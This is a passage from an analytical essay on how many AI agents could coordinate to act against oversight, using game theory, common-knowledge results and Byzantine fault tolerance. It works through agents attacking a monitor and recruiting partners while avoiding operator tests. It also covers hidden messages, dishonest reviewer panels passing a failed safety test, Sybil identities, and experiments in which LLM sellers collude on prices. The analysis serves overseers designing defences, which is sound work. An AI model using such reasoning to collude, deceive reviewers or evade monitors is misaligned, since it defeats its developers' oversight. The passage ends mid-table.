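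Copies of one model in similar situations would probably have nearly equal thresholds. Suppose 100 copies each join after seeing between 18 and 22 others act. If 17 agents act for some other reason, no copy joins them, but if 22 act, every copy does. An overseer would therefore mostly see either none of the copies act or all of them. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes an extreme case in which every member has a threshold of one. Each would join as soon as one other acted, but nobody acts because none will go first.

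Macy and Evtushenko then let people occasionally act by mistake. They simulated groups of 100, with thresholds drawn from Granovetter's bell curve at the tipping point. With no mistakes, an average of 25% took part. With an average error rate of 3%, whole groups joined within about 25 steps, and groups of 1,000 needed only about ten. Groups of ten remained hard to predict. The random sampling in a language model's output could have a similar effect. If every copy has a threshold of one and a 1% chance of acting unprompted at each step, at least one copy starts with a probability of about 10% per step among ten copies and 63% among 100. If the threshold is 20, a spontaneous start is practically impossible in either group.

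This complicates the case for mixing different models. A mixture lowers the correlation between agents, but it also spreads out their thresholds, so it may include the few agents willing to act first that a uniform group lacks. Uniform copies are less easily set off, but they are also harder to stop once enough of them have begun.

### When the strength of the target is uncertain

Agents that must all act at once cannot wait to see who joins. Economists analyse such cases with *global games*, in which each player has slightly different private information about the situation. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) sets out the theory, which others have applied to currency crises, bank runs and political upheaval. *Morris-Shin and Global Games* (Angeletos, 2004) derives the simplest version, in which an attack brings down a regime if enough people take part.

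Suppose a large number of agents decide simultaneously whether to attack a monitoring system. Each attacker loses *c* = 0.3 whatever happens and receives 1 if the attack succeeds, for a net gain of 0.7. An agent that stays out gets 0. The attack succeeds if the share of agents attacking is at least θ, which measures the system's strength.

If everyone knows that θ is 0.5, there are two equilibria. In one, all the agents attack and each gains 0.7. In the other, none attack, because a lone attacker would lose 0.3. The model doesn't determine which one occurs.

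Now suppose that no agent knows θ exactly. Each has its own estimate with a small error, and the errors are independent. This lack of shared knowledge is enough to produce a single prediction:

1. An attacker expects to gain the probability of success minus 0.3. Attacking therefore pays only if the probability of success is at least 0.3.
2. A low estimate of θ suggests that the system is weak and that other agents also have low estimates. There is therefore a cutoff, and agents attack if their estimates fall below it.
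3. An agent whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between attacking and staying out, so for this agent the probability of success must be exactly 0.3.
4. This agent can't tell whether its estimate is high or low compared with the others'. Any share of them, from none to all, is equally likely to have lower estimates. Those are the agents that attack, so every size of attack is equally likely from its point of view.
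5. Let θ\* be the strength of the strongest system that the attack can bring down. At that strength, the share attacking is just enough, so it equals θ\*. Weaker systems attract larger attacks, which succeed, and stronger ones attract smaller attacks, which fail. The attack therefore succeeds exactly when the share attacking is at least θ\*. If all shares are equally likely, the probability of this is 1 − θ\*.
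6. Setting 1 − θ\* equal to 0.3 gives θ\* = 0.7, or 1 − *c* in general.

When the errors are tiny, all the estimates are close to the true θ. Nearly every agent attacks a system that can withstand 65% of them, and almost none attack a system that can withstand 75%. If they all attacked the second system, it would also fall and each would gain 0.7, but none can rely on the others to attack. In Morris and Shin's analysis, these games generally involve such missed opportunities.

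The same method rules out other equilibria. An agent whose estimate is far below zero will attack regardless of what the others do, since it thinks the system will collapse by itself. An agent with a slightly higher estimate can count on such agents to attack, which makes attacking worthwhile for it too, and so on for higher estimates. A similar chain of reasoning runs downwards from agents that think the system could survive an attack by everyone, and the two chains meet at the cutoff.

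Morris and Shin point out that a player can skip this reasoning, assume that every possible number of other participants is equally likely, and choose the best response. On the panel of nine, a reviewer would treat anything from zero to eight other dishonest votes as equally likely. With the reviewer's vote, the false verdict would pass in five of these nine cases, those with four to eight other dishonest votes. If only dishonest voters gain, a dishonest vote is worth casting when the loss from casting it is below five-ninths of the gain, or 56%. If the company required unanimity, the verdict would pass in only one of the nine cases, and any loss above 11% of the gain would deter the reviewer.

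Both the voting rule and the cost of taking part therefore affect whether an attack happens. If the cost in the example above rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the strength of the strongest system the agents would attack falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

### Which assumptions fit AI agents

Free-riding requires separate payoffs, so that each agent prefers that another do the work. Operators create separate payoffs when they give agents individual goals. For example, the agents that flooded Anthropic's shared computer system were each trying to get their own jobs accepted. Copies that all want the same outcome have no reason to free-ride, and there was no free-riding in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

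Suppose each member of the group of four in Nöldeke and Peña's example values the benefit to the whole group as its own. Being decisive is then worth 4 instead of 1, so members contribute with probability 0.86, and the group succeeds 99% of the time, up from 91%. In their group of 23, where six contributors were needed, self-interested members did nothing. If they valued the benefit to all 23, that group would also succeed about 99% of the time. A developer therefore can't count on large numbers to discourage a coalition of copies with a common goal.

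An agent that cares only about the group's common goal may still refuse to act if it thinks too few others will, because a failed attempt could set the group back. In the global game, only attackers get the reward, so nobody free-rides, but attacks on strong systems still don't happen.

Fear of punishment is harder to carry over from rioters to AI agents. A larger crowd protects rioters because the police can only catch so many, but a developer may be able to stop every copy at once. However, a session that was going to end in an hour loses little by being stopped. It mainly loses the chance to finish what it was trying to do, and how much that matters depends on its goals.

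An agent's reason to join also depends on who is punished if the attack fails. In the global game, an agent that stays out is safe even if the attack fails. But if a developer responds to a failed attack by withdrawing every copy of the model, staying out offers no protection once others have attacked. Punishing all copies alike therefore gives an individual agent less reason to refuse, unless it treats its own choice as settling what all the copies choose. Such an agent would expect its refusal to prevent the attack.

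Independent errors are probably the least realistic assumption for copies of one model. Copies that read the same file may make the same error in estimating θ. Angeletos shows that the prediction of a single equilibrium holds only if private information is precise enough compared with public information. Otherwise there can again be more than one equilibrium, and overseers can no longer use the 1 − *c* rule to predict what will happen.

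The basic model also allows only one attempt. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) lets agents attack repeatedly. When an attack fails, everyone learns that the target is stronger than that attack, and another attack becomes possible only after agents have gathered new private information. Quiet periods therefore alternate with periods when an attack might happen. Agents whose sessions start with no record of earlier attempts would not know that an attack had failed and might try again at once.

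### Experiments with AI sellers

Sellers who try to collude on high prices face a pure free-rider problem, because each can earn more by slightly undercutting the others while their prices stay high. One seller can spoil the arrangement, so adding sellers makes it harder to sustain. Experiments on price collusion are therefore about the largest group that can sustain it, not the critical number.

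Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran such a market ten times for each number of sellers, using copies of a fairly small open model from DeepSeek. In each round, every seller saw its own past prices, sales and profits and its rivals' past prices, then set a new price. The sellers couldn't exchange messages and didn't know how demand depended on price. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit with a discount factor of 0.95, so profit in the next round counted for 95% as much as profit now. Each run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest for 100 consecutive rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

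| Sellers | Rounds until prices converged | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | not within 1,000 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues concluded that collusion weakens with four sellers and fails with five. They compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers are added, and under their demand formula it is about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. The last column uses these figures. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but by this measure they still charged well above the competitive level. Three sellers did best, reaching the price a single owner of all three businesses would have chosen.

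The round counts include the 100 rounds of stable prices, so two sellers actually settled after about 95 rounds and four after about 442. Convergence doesn't always mean collusion, since two sellers told to care only about immediate profit converged on the competitive price after 159 rounds.

The five sellers probably had enough incentive to collude, even though they failed to do so. Keppo and colleagues give a formula for how patient two sellers must be to sustain a high price if undercutting leads to permanent competitive pricing. The sellers' discount factor must be at least (*D* − *H*)/(*D* − *L*), where *H* is a seller's profit per round at the high price, *D* is its profit in a round when it undercuts, and *L* is its profit per round under competition. For the most profitable common price in this market, the minimum is about 0.39 with two sellers. The same calculation gives about 0.62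 with five, still far below the sellers' actual discount factor of 0.95. But the five sellers had to find a common price by watching one another. Their written reasoning grew more defensive as sellers were added, and Keppo and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to uncertainty about what rivals would do.

Some differences between two sellers limited the price rise more than others. Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one cut the rise from 22% to 10%, and hiding the rival's prices from one seller cut it to 7%. Two models of different sizes still reached 21%, but took 458 rounds to do so. The larger model set a price and the smaller one learned to follow.

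Anthropic reports much faster collusion in larger groups. It placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where all had the same wholesale costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". With no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public listings board.

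The contrast comes partly from what each experiment counted. Sellers that agreed on a price in round 3 and kept to it would not have met Keppo and colleagues' test until round 102. The private channel is another major difference. It lets agents propose a price instead of searching for one, and the five sellers seem to have failed in that search.

However, an agreement between sellers doesn't prove that prices are high. Each seller gains when its rivals charge more, whatever it charges itself, so it has a reason to promise a high price and then undercut them. Morris and Shin discuss a two-player game with this feature, in which the players cannot reach the best outcome by truthfully sharing what they know. Anthropic doesn't report whether its agents kept their agreements or how far prices rose.

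The closest comparison is with Anthropic's games without a private channel, where the two experiments may disagree. Whether they do depends on how high the matched prices were. Sellers of the same product with the same costs would also charge the same price under fierce competition, so prices that match to the penny are weak evidence of collusion by themselves. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but doesn't report price levels, the number of runs or results by group size, and three agents may have behaved quite differently from eight.

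If groups of eight did keep prices high without talking, the most likely explanation is that the agents were more capable. Anthropic's post is about frontier models, while the DeepSeek model was small even for its time. Keppo and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, a more capable model from OpenAI. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers priced 57% above the competitive level, and hiding the rival's prices from one of them only reduced this to 42%. These tests used five runs each and never more than two sellers, so it is unclear whether five copies of GPT-5-mini would have kept prices high where the DeepSeek copies failed. Instructing the two patient sellers to avoid collusion lowered their prices to 29% below the competitive level, a bigger change than any from adding sellers.

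## How agents learn that enough others will join

An AI seller that proposes a high price risks little if its rivals refuse. Proposing to switch off a monitor is much riskier, because any agent that receives the proposal might report it. The proposer has to find willing partners without exposing itself to unwilling ones. The recipient also takes a risk by agreeing, since the operator may have sent the proposal as a test.

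### Invitations and tests

Economists analyse such problems as *signaling games*. One player, the sender, has a hidden type, here either "willing agent" or "operator's test". The sender chooses a message. The receiver sees the message but not the type, and chooses a response, such as joining, ignoring the message or reporting it. In a *separating equilibrium*, different types send different messages, so the message reveals the type. In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing about the type.

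An operator who tests agents by posing as a willing one wants its messages to look the same as those of agents who really are willing (pooling). If willing agents write "I can turn off the log, will you help?", the operator can send the same words. To stand out, a willing agent needs a message that the operator would lose too much by imitating. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to either type, and that a willing agent would lose 4 by deleting real customer records as proof, while the operator would lose 15. Only a willing agent would gain by supplying the proof. But this fails if the operator can easily fake the deletion in a sandbox, and a real deletion gives overseers something to detect.

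Messages that take no resources to send, known as *cheap talk*, can still be informative when the sender has no reason to lie. If two willing agents need to meet on the same server and one writes that it will use server A, the other can believe it. A promise to take part is less reliable. In a game from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), two players get 4 points each if both take a risk and 2 each if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, it gets nothing and the cautious player gets 3. Taking the risk gives a higher expected score if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to take it too. But a player who intends to play safe also gains from convincing the other that it will take the risk, since it then gets 3 points instead of 2, so the promise carries no information.

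Suppose that half of all invitations are tests and the wording gives no clue which ones. If a plan needs five partners and their invitations are independent, the probability that all five are genuine is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A single test among them is enough to expose the agent. Joining a plan that needs one partner is worthwhile if the gain from success is larger than the loss from being caught, but with five partners the gain must be more than 31 times the loss.

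Carelessly designed tests weaken this protection. If a phrase appears in half of genuine invitations but only a tenth of tests, an invitation with that phrase is genuine with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), or 83%. Sending tests in batches also weakens it, as the table shows.

| Partners needed | All genuine, if invitations are independent | All genuine, if a fifth of groups are entirely genuine or entirely tests | All genuine, if every group is entirely genuine or entirely tests |
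|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |

When invitations are independent, each extra partner halves the chance, so a larger critical number makes recruitment much harder. In the last column, the critical number makes no difference. The situation is close to that column when an operator tests agents only in artificial companies full of fake colleagues, because one genuine colleague would show that the others are genuine too.

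Copies of one model tend to be willing in the same situations, which also removes much of the protection that comes from needing several agents. Suppose half of all agents are willing to join some plan. If willingness is independent, the chance that five others are all willing is about 3%. Now suppose the agents are copies, and that in half of all situations 95% of them are willing, while in the other half only 5% are. The overall share is still one half. But a willing copy can be 95% confident that it is in a situation where most copies are willing, and the chance that five others are also willing is about 74%.

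A copy can use this reasoning to predict what other copies would do, but not to check whether a message came from one of them, so a well-written test is as hard to recognise as before. Correlation is most dangerous when copies can act without inviting each other.

### What messages cannot establish

Agents that trust each other may still fail to act together, because each needs to know that the others will act and that the others know it will act too. A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain why common knowledge matters with a story about two generals.

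Two generals are camped on separate hills. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that it arrived, so general B sends an acknowledgement. B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. A must therefore acknowledge the acknowledgement, and the exchange never ends, even if the messenger gets through every time.

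Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough. If no message arrives, B doesn't know about the plan and can't join in. Suppose *k* messages are too few but *k* + 1 are enough. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals attack only together, the other must attack even if the last message is lost. So *k* messages are enough, which contradicts the assumption.

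The proof rules out a guarantee that the generals will attack together, but they could still have a good chance of doing so. If the messenger gets through 99% of the time, and A sends one message and attacks regardless while B attacks only if the message arrives, they will attack together 99% of the time. Most agents with a harmful plan would presumably accept those odds.

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes a case where even very good odds don't seem to help. The following version for AI agents adapts its payoffs from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001). A monitor is off on 49% of days, and only the first of two agents can see when. If both act while it is off, each gains 2. An agent that acts alone loses 4, and an agent that doesn't act gets 0. On other days, acting never benefits an agent. When the monitor is off, the first agent's software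 sends the second a message. The second agent's software confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost.

1. If the second agent receives nothing, the monitor is almost certainly on, so it stays out.
2. Suppose the first agent sends a message and gets no confirmation. Either its message or the confirmation got lost. Its own message is slightly the likelier of the two, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. So the second agent probably received nothing and will stay out.
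3. If the first agent acts, it loses 4 with a probability just over one half and gains at most 2 otherwise. That is an average loss of about 1, so it stays out.
4. If the second agent receives the first message but hears nothing after its reply, it faces the same odds and stays out. The same argument applies after any number of messages.

After 17 confirmations, the agents still act as if they had exchanged none. *Faulty Communication* finds that this result can also hold for more than two players.

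Few people would stay out after 17 confirmations, even though the theory recommends it. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that the problem is the assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Without that assumption, an agent may think its partner is likely to act after a few confirmations. With these payoffs, acting is the better choice if that probability is above two-thirds. Copies of one model might well learn in training to act after a few confirmations, and a copy could expect the others to do so because it does so itself. *contra common knowledge* goes further and argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world and matters less for coordination than people usually claim.

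Public announcements are unusually effective, even when everyone already knows what they say. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that he or she is muddy. Both say no the first time. Each then realises that the other must have seen mud, since a child who saw none would have said yes, so both say yes the second time. They already knew what their father announced, but if he had told each of them privately, they could never have worked it out. In the same way, 100 agents might each notice a fault in a monitor and do nothing until one of them posts about it where all can see, such as on a message board like the one in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

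Halpern and Moses also describe common knowledge that comes from belonging to a community, such as licensed drivers' knowledge of what a red light means. In a computer network, the equivalent is information that every machine has before it joins. Copies of a model can get this kind of knowledge from their shared weights, but they can't get current facts that way, such as which monitor is off today.

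### Which networks are enough

Most groups communicate through something between private messages and a public board. In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, Chwe (1999) asks which networks allow a group to act. In his model, each person has a threshold and revolts only if certain that at least that many people, including themselves, will revolt. Each person knows their own threshold, the thresholds of those who talk to them, and which of those people talk to each other.

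In a group of three people with a threshold of two, each person will revolt only if at least two of them do. If persons 1 and 2 talk to person 3 but hear from nobody, no one revolts. Person 3 knows that all three are willing, but also that the other two don't know this. If persons 1 and 2 talk to each other, both revolt. If they also talk to person 3, all three revolt.

In another example, four people each have a threshold of three. In one network, they form a square and each talks to two neighbours. Everyone knows of three willing people, counting themselves, but nobody revolts. Person 1, for example, can't rely on person 2, who doesn't know whether person 4 is willing. In a second network, persons 1, 2 and 3 all talk to each other, and person 4 talks only to person 3. This network also has four links, but persons 1, 2 and 3 revolt because their willingness is common knowledge among them.

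Chwe also considers a version in which people learn about others one link further away in each period. In this version, the square only delays a revolt, because by the second period all four people know about each other and revolt.

*Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) shows that the smallest networks sufficient for everyone to act place people in stages, from initial adopters to late adopters. People in each stage must have common knowledge among themselves and know about earlier stages. A large coalition may therefore need only a small *clique*, a group whose members all talk to each other, to start it, provided the clique's members have low thresholds.

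Links between close friends work best when thresholds are low, because friends of friends tend to know each other and small cliques form quickly. When thresholds are high, small cliques don't help, and links between acquaintances work better because they build large cliques sooner. Agents in small project teams with their own channels resemble close friends, so separate teams would defend better against plans that need many agents than against plans that need three or four.

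Chwe also argues that bandwagon models such as Granovetter's make collective action look too fragile. In Granovetter's altered crowd, where nobody was willing to be the second rioter, the two people with a threshold of 2 could join at the same time if they were able to talk to each other. Each would then see two other rioters, and the riot would spread to all 100.

People in Chwe's model never lie about their thresholds. If some messages in a clique might be tests, its members can no longer be certain of each other's thresholds, and they must again estimate how likely each invitation is to be genuine.

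### Acting without messages

Agents don't need invitations if they all find the same choice obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store with no agreed meeting place. They will probably find each other, because each will think of a place that seems obvious to both. Such a choice is called a *focal point*. Two people who each pick a random number from 1 to 100 will match 1% of the time, but when a match wins them a prize, people often choose 1, 50 or 100.

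Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions of this kind in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, using questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier study. The models often did as well as people or better, but people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions, where the models tended to choose the middle option. Asking the models to pick the option most culturally relevant to humans closed the gap.

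In these experiments, models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups. More reasoning did not help, and sometimes made coordination worse. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option in the list, although the researchers had shuffled the lists. If copies saw the options in the same order, this habit would lead them to the same choice. Showing each agent its options in a different order may be an easy way to disrupt some focal points.

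These experiments measured how often two players match, which can understate the danger from a large group. Suppose each copy independently picks one of three servers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Two copies match only 46% of the time. But if a plan needs at least 50 of 100 copies to pick the same server, there is about a 98% chance that they will.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single-round games with copies of themselves. The copies could not exchange messages, but each was told that the other players ran the same model. Scores range from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best. A score of 0 matches the worst equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, so a score slightly above 0 is a weak result. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna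 scored at least 0.86 in four.

The other 11 models, all smaller and with public weights, were much less consistent. When the two copies had to choose different actions, several of these models scored below −0.5 because the copies kept making the same choice. This suggests that copies of weaker models can converge on one target more easily than they can divide up a job.

Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the smaller models in games between teams of two or three agents. The models did best in threshold games, where each team had to reach a target number of agents choosing an action. They scored between 0.06 and 0.59 in these games with two actions to choose from, but only between −0.02 and 0.24 with three. The two frontier models did not play the team games because of the cost, so it is unclear how well the most capable models can reach a threshold without messages. Some of the games penalised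 a player that cooperated alone, but none included the possibility that another player was an operator's test.

### Would highly capable systems collude anyway?

Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of advanced AI, disagree about whether such obstacles would restrain systems much more capable than people. Drexler wants to use many different systems to answer questions, with some proposing answers and others criticising them. In 2022 he argued that collusion among them would be fragile if it needed many participants and would fail if even one defected. The systems should also have different histories and objectives, limited communication and little shared knowledge of their situation. Each should make one-off decisions instead of playing repeated rounds in which it can watch the others.

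Drexler claims only that people can arrange AI systems so that they don't collude, so an example of some other group that would collude doesn't refute him. He accepts that copies are a harder case, because they give the same deceptive answer to the same question and might support each other's deceptive answers to different questions. But he thinks some limits work even on copies. Restricted communication prevents plans that require new shared knowledge, and without a shared clock, copies can't act at the same moment. Overseers can also repeatedly restart a copy from a saved state to see how it behaves under different conditions, which makes some deceptions unwise.

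The first two limits fit well with Halpern and Moses's analysis, in which common knowledge is possible only in systems that allow simultaneous action. But these limits don't stop a plan that needs neither new information nor precise timing. For example, five of the nine reviewers could pass a failed safety test if each voted dishonestly when its turn came.

Yudkowsky replied that if 20 systems far smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it would be arrogant to think people could make them defect. He said each system could simulate a range of others it might be dealing with, and cooperate if the expected level of cooperation was above a threshold. He didn't expect a formal proof. He accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted they could do enough to protect people from stronger systems built a few months later. Drexler answered that people could use the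 weaker systems to design and build strong defences first.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, the 20 systems could all expect cooperation or all expect refusal, and either expectation would prove correct, so the rule alone doesn't determine what happens. As in global games, the result depends on where the expectations come from. Shared training, focal points and messages could each produce them, but Drexler's conditions weaken all three. Simulating other systems might show an agent which of them are generally willing to join, but it would also have to predict the operator's behavior to know whether a particular invitation is a test.

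The evidence on diversity is mixed. Aharon and colleagues' results suggest that unrelated models have more trouble coordinating, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that models from different providers and generations differ in how they cooperate. However, Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies make similar errors, which suggests that Yudkowsky's systems might be more alike than Drexler hopes.

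Drexler argues that adding systems can make collusion harder. One objection is that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough allies for a coup. Both views can be right, depending on how many members a plan needs. Suppose each member is independently willing with probability 30%. If every member must join, the chance that enough are willing is 0.2% in a circle of five and practically zero in a circle of 20. If any five are enough, the chance is still 0.2% in the small circle but 76% in the large one. The five would still have to find each other, and any of the other 15 members might report them.

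A related argument is that misaligned systems would ally against people even if the systems were hostile to each other. In this analogy, people are like a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers talk to each other more often than to the tribe, so they realize what it is doing and make their own bargain. Critics reply that colonial powers often fought each other, and that partly aligned systems might side with people. An operator can also have a system handle each request separately, with no memory of earlier ones and no information about who sent it.

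The comparison assumes that the rivals can talk freely, but an operator may be able to read every message and send false ones. The operator would lose that advantage if advanced systems could hide messages in ordinary text so that only similar systems could recognise them. Willing agents would then have a signal that the operator could not imitate, which a separating equilibrium requires. The operator might have to ask another copy of the same model to write the tests, and trust it not to warn the others.

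## How many dishonest agents a system of mutual checks tolerates

An operator who can't be sure that any single copy is honest can have several agents check each other and act only on what the group agrees on. Engineers have studied such arrangements since about 1980, for uses such as missile defence. They call any component failure a *Byzantine fault*, including one where the component sends different false messages to different partners, so the theory covers both deceptive and confused agents.

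### Why one liar defeats two honest partners

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commanding general who sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. Any of the lieutenants may be a traitor, and so may the commander. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must carry out the order he sent.

With only two lieutenants, a single traitor can make this impossible. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander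 can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority of the three versions he now has. If one lieutenant lies, the two true versions outvote his. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three versions and make the same decision. (They retreat if there is no majority.)

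A group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to cope with *f* traitors. Suppose nine generals could cope with three traitors. Then three generals could each simulate three of the nine, and a single traitor among them would control only three of the simulated generals. The three generals could therefore cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, doesn't lower the number of generals needed.

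The panel of nine reviewers seems to do better, since it can tolerate four dishonest members. It can do so because the company counts the votes, so no reviewer can give different votes to different colleagues. A simple majority of independent answers then needs only 2*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* dishonest ones. If the reviewers had to count the votes themselves by exchanging private messages, they could be sure of tolerating only two dishonest members.

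Unforgeable signatures make agreement easier. If a commander signs both an order to attack and an order to retreat, the lieutenants can compare the orders and see that he is a traitor. They can then both follow a fixed rule, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues prove that signatures let loyal generals agree however many traitors there are, as long as messages arrive reliably. But a vote among the members reflects honest opinion only if honest members are in the majority, which again takes 2*f* + 1 members. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), give the same figure for signed messages. Software agents would each need a secret key that the others can't read, which may be hard to ensure if they share a machine.

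Even with signatures, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faulty ones if messages can be delayed indefinitely, as on the internet. Castro and Liskov (1999) explain why in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. A group of *n* must be able to act after hearing from *n* − *f* members, because the other *f* may be faulty and never reply. But the silent members may just be slow, and *f* of those that replied may be faulty instead. The remaining *n* − 2*f* honest replies must outnumber the *f* faulty ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

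### Ten agents and a fourth liar

Ten agents can tolerate three faults. They must be able to act when three stay silent, so a decision needs the support of seven, called the *quorum*. Any two groups of seven share at least four agents (7 + 7 − 10). At most three of these can be dishonest, so at least one is honest and won't support two contradictory decisions.

A fourth dishonest agent removes this protection. Suppose the ten agents keep a shared record of whether a new model passed its safety test. The four liars tell three of the honest agents that it passed and the other three that it failed. If messages between the two honest groups are slow, each version gains seven supporters before anyone notices. The system that releases models could then receive a pass while an auditor receives a fail. If the messages were signed, the honest agents could later prove that four agents had supported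 both versions, but the model might already be in use. The four liars could also stop replying, which would leave six agents, one short of a quorum.

Changing the quorum makes one of these attacks harder and the other easier.

| Votes needed out of ten | Liars needed to pass two contradictory decisions | Silent agents needed to block all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
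| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

An operator who worries more about false approvals than about delays might require nine votes and accept that two agents can block everything.

Three liars can't stop a group of ten with a quorum of seven, but they can slow it down. In Castro and Liskov's algorithm, a leader proposes each decision, and the group replaces a leader that seems to have failed. If three liars lead in turn, the group wastes three rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) proposes removing the leader and having separate evaluator agents score every answer, but this works only if most of the evaluators are honest.

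### When the number of faults has no known limit

All these guarantees hold only if at most *f* members are faulty. Castro and Liskov also assume that members fail independently. To make this realistic, they suggest giving each member different software, a different operating system, a different password and a different administrator. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post about their paper, notes that separately written software is meant to keep any one bug from affecting more than a third of the members. But it adds that developers often make similar mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

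Copies of one model can have different passwords and administrators, but they all share the same weights. If each of ten agents has a 5% chance of a fault that makes it lie, and the faults are independent, four or more agents lie in about one run in 1,000. If the fault is a single defect that makes every copy lie, all ten lie in one run in 20, and adding more copies doesn't lower that rate.

Using several models helps only if there are enough of them. If ten agents run on three models, at least one model has four or more copies, so a defect in that model can exceed the limit of three dishonest agents. This is equivalent to the three-general problem, with each general standing for all the copies of one model. The group needs at least four models, with no more than three copies of each. Even this is enough only if no two models fail together, and the models on Kohli's panel of nine often did.

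Shared information can also mislead a mixed group. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), three different models debated questions after an attacker added a misleading sentence to the evidence they all read. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the group's initial decisions were wrong. After the debate, 59.5% were wrong, because the group abandoned five correct decisions for every wrong one it fixed.

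Larger panels may therefore be poor value. *AgentCity* (2026) models panels of three, five and seven judges. Colluders control these panels once they hold two, three and four seats respectively. Going from three judges to seven multiplies the cost of the work by 2.33. If all the judges run on the same model, their verdicts may be almost perfectly correlated, in which case most of the extra money is wasted.

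The limit on *f* also fails if a dishonest agent can add members. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the attack in which one participant poses as many. Seven agents can tolerate one liar, but if that liar registers three more identities, the group appears to have ten members, four of them dishonest, which is enough to split it. In general, if each dishonest participant can present *g* identities, a system that tolerates a given share of false identities tolerates only 1/*g* of that share in dishonest participants.

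A group might try to prevent this by testing whether each member has its own computer, for example by setting each one a hard puzzle. But Douceur shows that a participant with ten times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can pass ten tests, and that one computer can take the test repeatedly under different names unless everyone takes it at the same moment. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers also fails once enough members are dishonest, because they can vouch for any number of false identities.

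Douceur concludes that large systems need a central authority to issue identities. A company that runs its own agents can do this, as long as the agents can't open accounts, start new sessions or use each other's credentials. If agents can start sessions, the company could count all the sessions one agent starts as a single vote.

### Colluders who want something

Byzantine theory assumes that a faulty member might do anything, but some agents would break the rules only if they gained by it. In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern defined the *(k,t)-robust* equilibrium for groups that may contain both kinds. It withstands up to *k* members who collude for their own benefit and up to *t* members who behave arbitrarily.

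Such an equilibrium is easier to achieve with a trusted mediator, who collects everyone's private information and tells each member what to do. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) gives the conditions under which *n* members can get the same result just by talking to each other. The last column of the table applies these conditions to ten agents, one of which behaves arbitrarily.

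| Condition | What else the group needs | Colluders tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | nothing | 2 |
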